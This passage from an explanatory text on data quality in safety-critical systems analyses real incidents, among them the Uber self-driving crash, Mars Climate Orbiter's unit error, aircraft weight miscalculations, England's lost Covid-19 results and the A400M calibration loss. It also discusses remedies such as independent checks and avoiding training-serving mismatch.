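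Accounts differ on what the system could recognise. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that it could classify an object as a pedestrian only if the object was near a crossing. The final report says that it could identify pedestrians elsewhere but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It might still predict that a pedestrian would cross if it classified the person consistently and could measure their movement. Fortune (2019) quotes an NTSB document saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which is compatible with the final report.

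Uber left people who cross the road away from crossings out of its software's assumptions, although it knew they were common. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers told investigators that they had met such pedestrians, and the drivers' training included these encounters.

The fault lay mainly in the software's design, which discarded earlier positions and gave some pedestrians no goal. Training data may also have contributed to the failure to recognise a person with a bicycle, for instance if it included few such examples at night, but the NTSB does not say so. It says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

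The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television programme on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributory factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributory factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The misclassification comes under inadequate risk assessment, as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and managed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, to avoid possible interference between the radars.

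After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a car with the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is useful evidence, but Uber knew exactly what the software had to recognise. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, got stronger evidence about the disabled Volvo system from physical tests. An ordinary car of the same model, approaching a moving dummy with a bicycle, either avoided it or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

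### Waymo's utility pole and later recalls

In May 2024 a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix underestimated the danger from a wooden utility pole, much as the system in Tempe had underestimated the danger from a person. The car was pulling over in an alley, with nobody on board, when it hit the pole at low speed. The poles in the alley stood level with the road surface instead of behind a kerb. Nobody was hurt, and in June Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles.

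Waymo's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a combination of conditions. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road and in the car's intended path, and the map did not show a hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The software had also given the pole a low damage score, which estimates how much harm hitting an object would cause. Waymo corrected both the scoring and the maps.

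The fault therefore lay in both data and design. The map was incomplete because it lacked the edge. The damage score worked like a label, because it determined whether the car treated the object as something to avoid. A low score makes sense for a drifting plastic bag, since braking hard for one can be dangerous, but the same score on a pole removes the reason to steer around it. The recall report does not make clear whether the score came from poor training examples or from a rule that an engineer wrote. According to the report, a collision was possible only when all the conditions were present, so a correct map or a correct score would have been enough to prevent it.

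Later recalls have been harder to classify. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because it made collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers more likely. The training data may have included too few thin barriers, but these are also hard for sensors to detect, and the public summary of the recall describes the behaviour without tracing it to either problem. In the same month Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after one of its cars in Las Vegas wrongly predicted what another car would do. In December 2025 Waymo issued another recall because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. All three could be counted as failures to recognise or predict something, but outsiders cannot tell whether the right repair would be new data, new code or both. Recall reports would be more useful to other developers if regulators required companies to state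 whether the remedy changed maps, labels or training examples.

### Missing labels in a public driving dataset

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their training labels, but anyone can inspect a public dataset. In early 2020 Roboflow, a computer vision company, hand-checked 15,000 images in a driving dataset that thousands of students had used, from the online school Udacity. Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists* reports that 4,986 of the images, or 33%, had problems. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists were unlabelled. Another 217 images had no labels at all, although they showed vehicles, people or street lights.

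Some of the 4,986 images had less serious faults, such as duplicate or oversized boxes around objects, so the total is not a count of unlabelled people. A missing label is worse than a missing image. If a cyclist appears in a photograph without a label, training treats that part of the picture as background and adjusts the model away from recognising the cyclist. Leaving the photograph out would not have had this effect. Similar errors in a test set distort the model's score.

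Nobody has traced an accident to these labels. Roboflow's founder, Brad Dwyer, told Sophos that he did not think poor data quality had anything to do with Herzberg's death. Udacity replied that it had made the dataset only for teaching, had never claimed the labels were complete, and had run its car only on a closed track, and that the project had been inactive for three years. That is a reasonable defence of the original use, but the dataset's open licence allowed anyone to copy it for other purposes. Dwyer also said that the dataset was particularly poor compared with those he had examined in other fields, so the 33% figure cannot be used to judge the labels that car manufacturers use.

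### Asthma and pneumonia

Labels can also mislead when they are all correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) described an American project from the 1990s that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat others at home. One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

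Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked well enough that these patients really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. The records will show a death rate of 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others, so a model trained on these records will rank asthma patients as safer. If a hospital then used the model to send asthma patients home, it would withdraw the treatment that had kept them alive.

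A test set from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because the asthma patients in it would also have received intensive care. The dangerous rule would therefore improve the model's score. Unlike the health score in the previous section, this model had the right target, death, but its data lacked a record of how treatment had affected the outcome.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but nobody could read what they had learned. The researchers suspected that the networks had also picked up the asthma pattern, and possibly others that nobody had noticed, so they decided against using them on patients. As a result, the documented fault caused no known harm. The 2015 paper proposed a type of model that graphs each factor's contribution, so that doctors can inspect and correct it. Such a graph helps only if the person looking at it knows enough medicine to question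 a line that slopes the wrong way. Adding the treatment to the records would also help, but very few asthma patients went without intensive care, so the records still could not show how asthma patients would have fared without it.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the reading too high in people with darker skin. Analysing a blood sample from an artery is more accurate.

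*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson, Iwashyna and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from American hospital patients. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

The error also affects treatment. In a study of patients with Covid-19, Fawzy, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that falsely high readings were associated with delays in recognising that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment. Both studies relied on the race in hospital records, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers measure skin tone directly and test new oximeters on at least 150 people, instead of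 the previous minimum of 10.

A machine learning model can inherit this error in two ways. If the reading is an input, as in a system that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse, the model will receive a falsely healthy value for some patients. If the developers use a low reading as the label for "needs oxygen", the model will learn to classify those patients as not needing it. Removing race from the inputs would not help in either case, because the error is already in the reading.

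This part of the argument is an inference from how the device and the training process work, and neither study measured harm from a model. A hospital can test for such harm by comparing the model's answers with blood results, across the range of skin tones, in patients who had a blood sample at nearly the same time as an oximeter reading. Most patients with such samples are very ill, so the comparison provides weaker evidence about people on ordinary wards or at home.

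## Entering, converting and transferring data

Data that was accurate when collected can still be misinterpreted or lost before it reaches the program that uses it. For example, a clerk types a figure into a form, one program writes it to a file, and another program reads the file and converts the figure. The file usually doesn't explain what the figure means. The receiving program may get "10" with no indication of whether the unit is pounds or newtons, or a blank that could mean zero, unknown or not yet entered. Whole records can also be lost if the file is too small to hold them all.

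### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. On 23 September 1999 the spacecraft fired its main engine to enter orbit. Controllers lost its signal 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never recovered it. The main source is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

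The error concerned very small pushes from the spacecraft's thrusters. Sunlight pressing on the solar panel tended to turn the spacecraft, and spinning wheels on board absorbed the turning by changing speed. When the wheels neared their limit, the small thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course, so the navigators needed to know the size of each nudge.

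Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file. The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force second equals 4.45 newton-seconds. The navigation software read the values as newton-seconds, so it underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

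The spacecraft's mass at launch was 629 kilograms, so the illustrative firing would change its speed by about 7.1 centimetres a second, while the navigation software would allow for only 1.6. Such errors build up over a nine-month journey. Even without the effect of gravity, an error of one millimetre a second, left uncorrected for 100 days, puts a spacecraft about 8.6 kilometres from its expected position.

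The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They had assumed that the spacecraft resembled the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar panels were symmetrical, but Mars Climate Orbiter had a panel on only one side. Its engineers had planned to turn it over once a day to cancel the effect of sunlight, then decided that this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

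| Stage | Closest approach to Mars on the first pass |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates during the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine fired | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude considered survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with corrected impulses | 57 km |

Every estimate made before arrival was above 80 kilometres, but the estimates kept falling as new data came in. Random errors would have moved them up as well as down. Calculations based only on the Doppler shift of the radio signal consistently put the path closer to the planet than the others did, which was another warning to the navigators.

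For the first four months of the flight, the files had so many format errors that the navigators could not use them, and they worked from emails telling them when the thrusters fired. They began using the files in April 1999, after the format was corrected, and within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the firings. The cause was harder to find because Doppler measurements show only motion towards or away from the Earth, and the thrusters pushed mainly at right angles to that line.

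The spacecraft's own calculations of each change in velocity offered a better comparison. The spacecraft made them in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of reporting them through the project's formal anomaly system. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the altitude, but nobody had prepared the analysis or procedures for it. The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies four days after the loss, and the error was discovered two days later.

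The popular explanation that one team used English units and another used metric comes from the first announcement by JPL, which managed the mission, *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. The explanation is correct, but the teams also had a written specification of the units, which the programmers did not follow. The investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end against the specification. NASA (2009) therefore attributes the loss to a verification process that failed to confirm that the software met its requirements. This account is more useful to other projects because they can't prevent every programming mistake, but they can calculate one thruster firing by hand and compare the result with the file.

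### Two pilots with the same wrong weight

An airliner's take-off speeds and engine thrust depend on its weight. Before each flight, airlines calculate this weight by adding up standard weights for the passengers, the weight of bags and cargo, and the fuel, rather than weighing the loaded aircraft. If the total is too low, the pilots may set too little thrust and raise the nose before the aircraft is fast enough to fly, so that the tail hits the runway.

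On 1 August 2014, both pilots of a Qantas Boeing 737 leaving Sydney for Darwin entered a weight of 66,400 kilograms into the tablet software that calculates take-off speeds. The aircraft weighed 76,400 kilograms. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports in *Data entry error and tailstrike involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZR* that the captain dropped the leading "1" from the fuel figure while adding up the weight on a notepad. The first officer calculated the weight correctly but typed it wrongly. The pilots compared their figures, which matched. The captain raised the nose about 10 knots too early, and the tail touched the ground just hard enough to scrape paint off its protective skid.

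It looks like an extraordinary coincidence that two independent mistakes produced the same number. But losing the "1" from a five-digit fuel figure takes away exactly 10,000 kilograms, and so does typing 6 for 7 at the start of 76,400. Slips in a single digit often change a total by a round amount, so two wrong entries are more likely to agree than two random numbers would be. (ATSB calls the first officer's slip a transposition, meaning two swapped digits, but swapping the first two would have given 67,400.)

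The crew could also have found the error by comparing two speeds. The aircraft's computer calculated the weight separately and derived a reference speed from it, which had to be within one knot of the speed from the tablet. The computer showed 149 knots and the tablet 139. Both pilots were used to small differences and looked at the last digit, which was 9 in both speeds. The captain had also just set another speed of 149 knots on a different panel. A display showing the difference between the speeds, "10", would have been much harder to misread than two similar numbers. Qantas now also requires crews to check the weight in the aircraft's computer against the final load sheet, which lists what is on board.

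### Passengers counted as the wrong kind of person

In the Sydney case, the source document was correct. Three months earlier, on 9 May 2014, another Qantas 737 left Canberra with a load sheet that was already wrong when the pilots received it. The airline had recorded 87 primary school children among the 150 passengers as adults weighing 87 kilograms each.

ATSB's *Loading issue involving a Boeing 737, VH-VZO* (2014) describes how a travel agent filled in a template for a group but left blank the field that distinguished adults, children and infants. The template marked the field as mandatory, but the upload still went through. An email to check-in staff gave the group's average age as 12 but included no weights. A staff member found no children recorded in the booking and assumed everyone was an adult.

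Qantas's standard weight for a child aged 2 to 11 was 32 kilograms. If all 87 children had been under 12, entering them at the adult weight of 87 kilograms would have added 87 × (87 − 32), or 4,785 kilograms. The actual excess depends on their ages, because Qantas used the adult weight from the age of 12. The review after the flight estimated it at about 3.5 to 5 tonnes. With an excess of 55 kilograms per child, 3.5 tonnes corresponds to about 64 children under 12. Even a correct entry would have given a 12-year-old the weight of an average adult, so the categories were too coarse for a school party.

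The overestimated weight led the crew to use more speed and thrust than they needed, which added a safety margin, but it also made the balance calculation wrong. The children were sitting together at the back, so the load sheet placed several tonnes there that did not exist, and the crew adjusted the tail for an aircraft heavier at the rear than theirs was. On take-off the nose felt heavy, and the captain had to pull back hard on the controls. The aircraft exceeded its calculated take-off safety speed by about 25 knots but flew normally afterwards. The submarine in the previous section had a cautious default, which was to treat an unknown vessel as a trawler. There is no such default for a passenger of unknown age, because assuming the heavier weight protects the speed calculation but can upset the balance. Someone who knows the passenger's age has to supply it.

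The same group had flown out from Perth four days earlier with the same wrong entries, and the crew noticed nothing unusual. An uneventful flight is therefore poor evidence that the data entered for it was correct.

In July 2020, the check-in software of TUI, a holiday airline, counted women with the title "Miss" as children. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a girl and "Ms" a woman. On a flight from Birmingham to Majorca on 21 July, the software gave 38 women the child's weight of 35 kilograms instead of the woman's weight of 69. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) gives the resulting shortfall as 1,244 kilograms, although 38 × 34 is 1,292. Two other TUI flights left the UK with the same kind of error that day.

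The airline had known about the fault since 10 July. Staff went through upcoming bookings and changed "Miss" to "Ms" by hand, but they did not work at weekends. An automatic correction followed on 17 July, but it could not change the records of passengers who had already checked in. Online check-in for the Tuesday flight opened early on Monday, before staff had corrected its bookings. The pilots noticed that the load sheet showed 65 children where the flight plan had 29. The captain thought the number high but plausible, because he had seen passengers cancel and change trips at short notice just before the pandemic grounded the airline for several months.

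Nobody was in danger, because the pilots had allowed for a slight tailwind although the air was calm, and the thrust they set was just above what the true weight required. The case shows how a conversion can add meaning that the original data did not have. Passengers chose a title when they booked, and the software turned it into an age and then into a weight. The airline's acceptance tests had not covered titles.

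### How common weight errors are

ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011) covers 20 international and 11 Australian accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009. They include the loss of a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, after its crew used the previous flight's weight, and a tail strike by an Airbus A340 in Melbourne in 2009, after somebody entered a weight 100 tonnes too low. Of the contributing factors that ATSB identified in the international cases, 39% were crew actions such as poor checking, 31% were missing or inadequate safeguards, and 27% were local conditions such as time pressure and distraction.

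EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a newer count in *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025). It covers 118 investigated occurrences between 1998 and 2023, of which 18 were accidents, five of them fatal. The total includes take-offs from the wrong place as well as weight errors. Adding up EASA's categories gives 45 occurrences involving weight and balance, which make up 38% of the total but include 14 of the 18 accidents. In 17 of the 45, somebody entered a wrong figure by hand, and in 14 the crew used the weight of the aircraft without its fuel as the take-off weight.

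The two counts overlap and use different criteria, so they cannot show whether the problem is growing. Both leave out errors that crews corrected or that nobody noticed. ATSB cites French research from 2008 that found such errors are frequent but crews usually catch them. More recent cases have involved load sheets as well as typing errors. At East Midlands Airport in December 2023, a cargo crew used the wrong load sheet and had a tail strike in an aircraft about 10 tonnes heavier than they thought, according to AAIB (2024). ATSB's *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025) describes a Qantas 737 that left Canberra a year later with 51 of its passengers listed as not on board, which made the recorded weight 4,291 kilograms too low.

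### San Bernardino

Underestimating weight has also killed people on the railways. On 12 May 1989, a Southern Pacific freight train carrying the mineral trona ran out of control down a long slope and derailed on a curve in San Bernardino, California. Two crew members and two people in houses beside the track died.

The shipping papers did not give the weight of the load, so a railway clerk estimated it at about 60 tons for each of the 69 wagons. Each wagon actually held about 100 tons. According to the NTSB's 1990 report on the accident, the loaded wagons weighed about 8,900 tons in total, but their recorded weight was 6,151 tons. The pull of gravity down a slope is proportional to weight, so the brakes had to resist about 45% more force than the crew had planned for.

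The crew had the wrong weight for the train, and the engineer at the front also believed that more of the locomotives' electric brakes worked than actually did. These brakes slow a train by using the motors as generators. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the failure to establish and communicate the true weight, the failure to communicate the state of the electric brakes, and an operating rule that gave inadequate guidance on speed and braking for the slope.

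Thirteen days later, a petrol pipeline beside the track burst and killed two more people. The NTSB attributed the rupture to inadequate inspection and testing, which had missed damage from earth-moving machinery. Better weight data might have prevented these deaths, but only by preventing the derailment that led to them.

The clerk's figure was an estimate, but the train documents given to the crew did not mark it as one. A note such as "estimated, shipper's weight missing" would have given the crew a reason to assume the wagons were full.

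### England's missing Covid-19 results

In the autumn of 2020, Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency, received test results from commercial laboratories as text files. An automatic process loaded them into spreadsheet templates and passed them to the national case count and to contact tracers. On 4 October, PHE announced that 15,841 positive results from 25 September to 2 October had been missing from the daily figures.

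The templates used an old Excel format, XLS, which holds 65,536 rows, and any rows beyond that were lost. The BBC's *Excel: Why using Microsoft's tool caused Covid-19 results to be lost* (2020) explained that each result took up several rows, so a template could hold only about 1,400 cases. These figures imply about 47 rows per case, far more than "several" suggests. The format introduced in 2007 holds 1,048,576 rows, but moving to it would only have raised the limit.

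The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes the results as "silently deleted by Excel". "Silently" is apt, because people who relied on the data got no warning that some of it was gone. "By Excel" is less fair, since the row limit was well known and PHE's developers had chosen the outdated format. The fault also had no effect while numbers were low. A fixed limit loses records only when there are many of them, which in an epidemic is when they matter most.

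The people whose cases were missing had received their test results in the normal way, so they knew to isolate. The harm came from the delay in tracing their contacts. PHE passed the missing cases to the tracers by 3 October, up to about a week late. On 5 October the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that tracers had so far reached about half of those people.

The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used the accident to estimate the effect of contact tracing. Some areas had lost a much larger share of their cases than others, apparently by chance, so Fetzer and Graeber compared what happened next in otherwise similar areas. In a November 2020 working paper, *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, they associated the lost results with more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 additional deaths.

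These numbers are statistical estimates, and nobody can identify the people concerned. They imply about eight extra infections for each missing case over roughly six weeks, which is arithmetically possible. If an infection takes six days to pass from one person to the next and each person infects 1.2 others, one extra infection at the start grows to a total of about 13 over seven rounds, so failing to trace a case would need to cause only about 0.6 extra infections directly. But even 0.6 requires tracing to have worked well, and in the same month that the losses began, the government's scientific advisers had judged that test and trace was having only a marginal effect on transmission. The estimate also assumes that the worst-affected areas did not differ in other ways, such as how many students had just returned to university. The lost results probably led to additional infections and deaths,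 but the totals are much less certain than the count of 15,841 missing cases.

### Defences and their gaps

The table compares five common defences. Typed units are a programming technique that attaches a unit to each value, so the program converts pounds to newtons or rejects calculations that mix them.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typed units | A program that mixes pounds and newtons | A bare number in a file; a wrong unit label at the source |
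| Required fields | A blank where the program needs a value | A wrong value, a guess, or a value left over from earlier |
| Row counts and totals | Lost records | Wrong values in records that arrive; losses and duplicates that cancel out |
| Independent entry | Most slips by one person | Errors in a shared source; slips that happen to agree |
| Plausibility limits | Impossible or extreme values | Wrong values within the normal range |

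Typed units would have protected Mars Climate Orbiter only if they had extended to the data file passed between programs. A program can track units correctly in memory and still write only "10" to a text file, which leaves the next program without the unit. To prevent this, the first program has to write the unit next to the number, and the second has to reject any number without one.

A required field works only if the software enforces it, and the Qantas template did not do this. When the software does enforce it, someone in a hurry will enter anything that gets them to the next screen, so the form needs an "unknown" option that sends the case to somebody for follow-up. A check for blanks also accepts an old value that nobody has replaced, as in the tail strike at Chambéry, where the crew's calculation used the previous flight's weight.

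Comparing record counts would have revealed the Covid-19 losses at once, provided that PHE took the first count from the laboratory's original file. Counting the rows in the spreadsheet before and after sending it would have given the same number twice, because the spreadsheet was already truncated. Comparing totals gives some protection against wrong values. For example, if the booking for a group of 95 people adds up to 8,265 kilograms, a total calculated from their actual ages will differ, but somebody has to obtain the ages first.

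Limits did little in any of these cases. A weight of 66.4 tonnes is normal for a 737, and the captain had recently flown at about that weight. Tighter limits, such as a comparison with the flight plan, would help, but TUI's pilots made that comparison and explained away the difference. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's *Take-off Performance* (2026), most modern aircraft offer only limited automatic protection and may accept a calculation based on a wrong weight.

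The most effective check in these cases would have been a second figure obtained independently of the first. Entering the same load sheet twice can reveal a typing error, but not that the sheet wrongly lists passengers as adults. The orbiter's own calculation of its velocity changes was an independent figure of this kind. A weighbridge for the trona wagons, or sensors that weigh an aircraft through its landing gear, would have provided one too.

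### Preparing data twice for machine learning

Machine learning systems add another step where data can lose its meaning, because developers often use two different programs to prepare it. One program processes months of stored records for training. The other, often written by a different team, prepares each new record within a fraction of a second during operation. A difference in how the two programs prepare data is called a training-serving mismatch.

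Suppose a hospital model adds two points for each unit of lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe illness, and one point for every 10 heartbeats a minute above 60. It alerts a nurse at 8 points. A patient has a heart rate of 110 and no lactate result yet. The training program fills the gap with the average value, 2, so the patient scores 4 + 5 = 9 and the nurse gets an alert. The live program fills the gap with 0, so the same patient scores 5 and the nurse gets no alert, even though the model is identical. A test set will not reveal the problem if the developers prepared it with the training program.

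Google found a mismatch of this kind in its app store. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers compared the data that a recommendation model received in operation with its training data from the same day. A few inputs were always present in the training data but always missing from the operating logs. Until then, the model had kept making recommendations that nobody had reason to think were faulty. After the engineers removed the mismatch, the rate at which visitors to the store's main page installed apps rose by 2%. The case is well documented because it includes a live comparison with and without the fault, but the only harm was to sales.

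*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott, Boag and colleagues, 2019) describes models trained on intensive care records from a Boston hospital and tested on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record-keeping system, after which the same measurement could appear under a different code. The researchers scored each model by how often it gave a higher risk of death to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For one type of model, this score fell by 0.29 across the change. It fell by only 0.06 when the researchers first grouped the codes by clinical meaning, so that every code for heart rate counted as heart rate. Most of the loss therefore came from how the data were labelled rather than from changes in patients or treatment. The study used old records, so no patient was at risk.

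Filling in missing values can also discard information, even when both programs do it in the same way. A doctor who orders a test usually has a reason. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals and found that, for 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of survival. A program that replaces each missing result with the average makes an untested patient look like a tested patient with an ordinary result. Developers can keep the distinction by adding an input that records whether the value was measured. But the model may then rely on doctors' ordering habits and become less reliable if a hospital starts giving everyone the test on admission.

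Records can also drop out when developers join two tables, for example by matching patients with their blood results. The usual type of join keeps only patients who appear in both tables. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department and 100 of them die. Blood results exist for 900 people; of the other 100, 40 died before anyone took a sample and 60 went home quickly. After the join, the table holds 900 patients and 60 deaths, so the recorded death rate falls from 10% to 6.7%. Counting rows would reveal the loss of a tenth of the patients, which might seem tolerable, but not the loss of 40% of the deaths, including the fastest and perhaps the most preventable. Developers should count outcomes as well as rows before and after each join, and look at who is missing.

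Using one program to prepare data for both training and operation removes many mismatches and is usually the best remedy. It doesn't protect against an error in the shared program, such as reading pounds as kilograms, and the inputs may still differ if live records arrive before the laboratory has completed them. To find such differences, developers can save the exact values the model received in operation, prepare the same patients' records again with the program used for training, and compare the two sets value by value. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators could have made the same kind of comparison between the ground file and the spacecraft's own figures.

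## Loading settings and parameters into the system

Correct data can also be lost, or wrong data introduced, when somebody loads data into the equipment that will use it. Configuration data consists of the settings, constants and calibration values that adapt a general system to one installation. For example, every engine on an aircraft may run the same control program, but each needs its own calibration values.

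Configuration data can change a system's behaviour as much as code does. Suppose a train's computer applies the brakes whenever the speed exceeds a stored limit. Raising the limit from 30 to 80 kilometres an hour has the same effect between those speeds as deleting the instruction to brake. But settings often get less testing than code, partly because suppliers test their programs before customers have chosen the real values. There are also many combinations to test, since even ten on-off settings allow 1,024. Organisations may also review a new setting less strictly than new code. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Boeing used configuration data to give the 737 MAX's nose-lowering system more authority, without a new safety assessment.

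### The A400M crash

On 9 May 2015, a new Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville minutes into a test flight, killing four of the six crew. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus Confirms Engine Failure on Military Plane Crash in Spain* (2015) reproduces an Airbus statement of what Spain's military investigators had confirmed by early June. After lift-off, three of the four engines stayed at one power setting and did not respond normally to the crew. Power fell when the pilots moved the levers to idle, but the pilots could not raise it again.

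Airbus blamed the A400M crash on engine-control software that its workers had installed incorrectly during production, according to AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015). Airbus checked the aircraft it had already delivered and found no similar fault.

Unnamed sources were the first to say that data was missing. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reported that the inquiry was at an early stage, and that investigators were mainly examining the possibility that somebody had accidentally wiped the "torque calibration parameters" of three engines while installing software. Torque is the twisting force on the shaft that drives the propeller. Each engine's computer needs calibration values specific to that engine to interpret its torque measurements.

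Better but still indirect evidence came two years later. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017), a Reuters report, drew on extracts from the investigators' confidential findings and on three people familiar with the inquiry. The extracts confirmed that the data was missing. A first attempt to install the software failed and wiped the files for three engines, and the next upload did not restore them. The Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of air accidents, still rates its entry on the crash as based only on news, social media or unofficial sources.

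Hepher's sources said the engines froze at maximum power without the data. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced thrust, unaware that the three engines could now give only full power or idle. The pilots had no training for this situation. Some experts asked whether the pilots could have ignored the controllers and climbed before touching the thrust levers. Airbus said that several factors had contributed.

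The engine makers had warned Airbus and the European regulator in October 2014 that installation errors could erase engine data without alerting technicians before take-off. According to the pilots' forum thread *Missing calibration parameters on 3 engines, detected after getting airborne*, Reuters saw a safety document that put the crew's first warning at 400 feet above the ground. The investigators concluded that the 2014 warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation process. The engine makers and Airbus disagreed about whose staff should have installed the software.

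### The Cambrian line's missing speed restrictions

Settings also went missing on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017, this time without causing an accident. The line has no trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, and equipment on the train enforces both. Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. The main source is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the final report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

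Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself because a train had requested a permission that belonged to another train. Such restarts were a deliberate safety response and happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory but not the permanent ones, so a second system, GEST, had to send the temporary limits again. That night it failed to do so, probably because its database was corrupt. RAIB could not confirm this because staff lost the relevant logs while restoring the service.

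Before letting trains run, the signallers compared the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list, as their procedure required. The two matched, but the screen was still showing the restrictions from before the restart. One part of the GEST program, which RAIB calls the Operation thread, sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and also processed the information for the screen, so both functions stopped when it failed. The failure also left the button for resuming the service active when it should have stayed disabled.

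The next morning, three trains ran over the line without their drivers reporting anything, although drivers were supposed to know the restrictions from weekly notices. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. A train covers 100 metres in 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h, compared with 12 seconds at 30 km/h, so anyone on the crossing would have had much less time to get clear.

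The designers had built GEST to a lower safety standard than the radio block centre and relied on the signallers' check to compensate. For that to work, the information on the screen had to travel by a separate route from the restrictions. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated this explicitly. RAIB thought the programmers in Spain, who worked from a specification written in France, probably did not know it was necessary.

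The same arrangement was planned for a French high-speed line, but its signallers had no GEST screen, so checking the restrictions would have been awkward. The design was changed to use memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, could have made the same change in Wales but believed the signallers' check was sufficient. Making the restrictions permanent would also have protected them. Some had been in force since 2014, although under the industry standard temporary restrictions should not normally last more than six months. Network Rail, which owns the Welsh line, had kept them temporary because it planned to close or improve the crossings.

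After the incident, staff entered the restrictions by hand and ran a test train after every restart. They later replaced this with a second restart and a check against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also confirmed daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. RAIB recommended a technical solution that did not depend on the signallers' check. The rail regulator closed that recommendation in March 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *RAIB Report*).

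### The Cedars-Sinai scanner

A wrong setting can be harder to detect than a missing one because the equipment still runs. In February 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles began using a new protocol for CT scans of blood flow in the brain. Staff reportedly reset the scanner incorrectly. Over the next 18 months, 206 patients received about eight times the intended dose of radiation, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The hospital blamed "a misunderstanding about an embedded default setting applied by the machine".

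The error came to light in August 2009, when a patient reported losing patches of hair. Some patients also had reddened skin. A US Food and Drug Administration notice that October gave the doses as 3 to 4 grays, instead of a maximum of 0.5. Temporary hair loss usually starts at around 3 grays. At three times the intended maximum, or 1.5 grays, patients would probably have had no visible symptoms, and the error could have gone on for longer.

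The FDA advised hospitals to check the dose that a scanner normally displays on its control panel. An operator who knew the dose should be about 0.5 grays could have stopped at the first patient. But operators who see the same high dose every day may come to think it is normal, so the expected dose needs to be written next to the protocol.

### Settings for another aircraft or launch site

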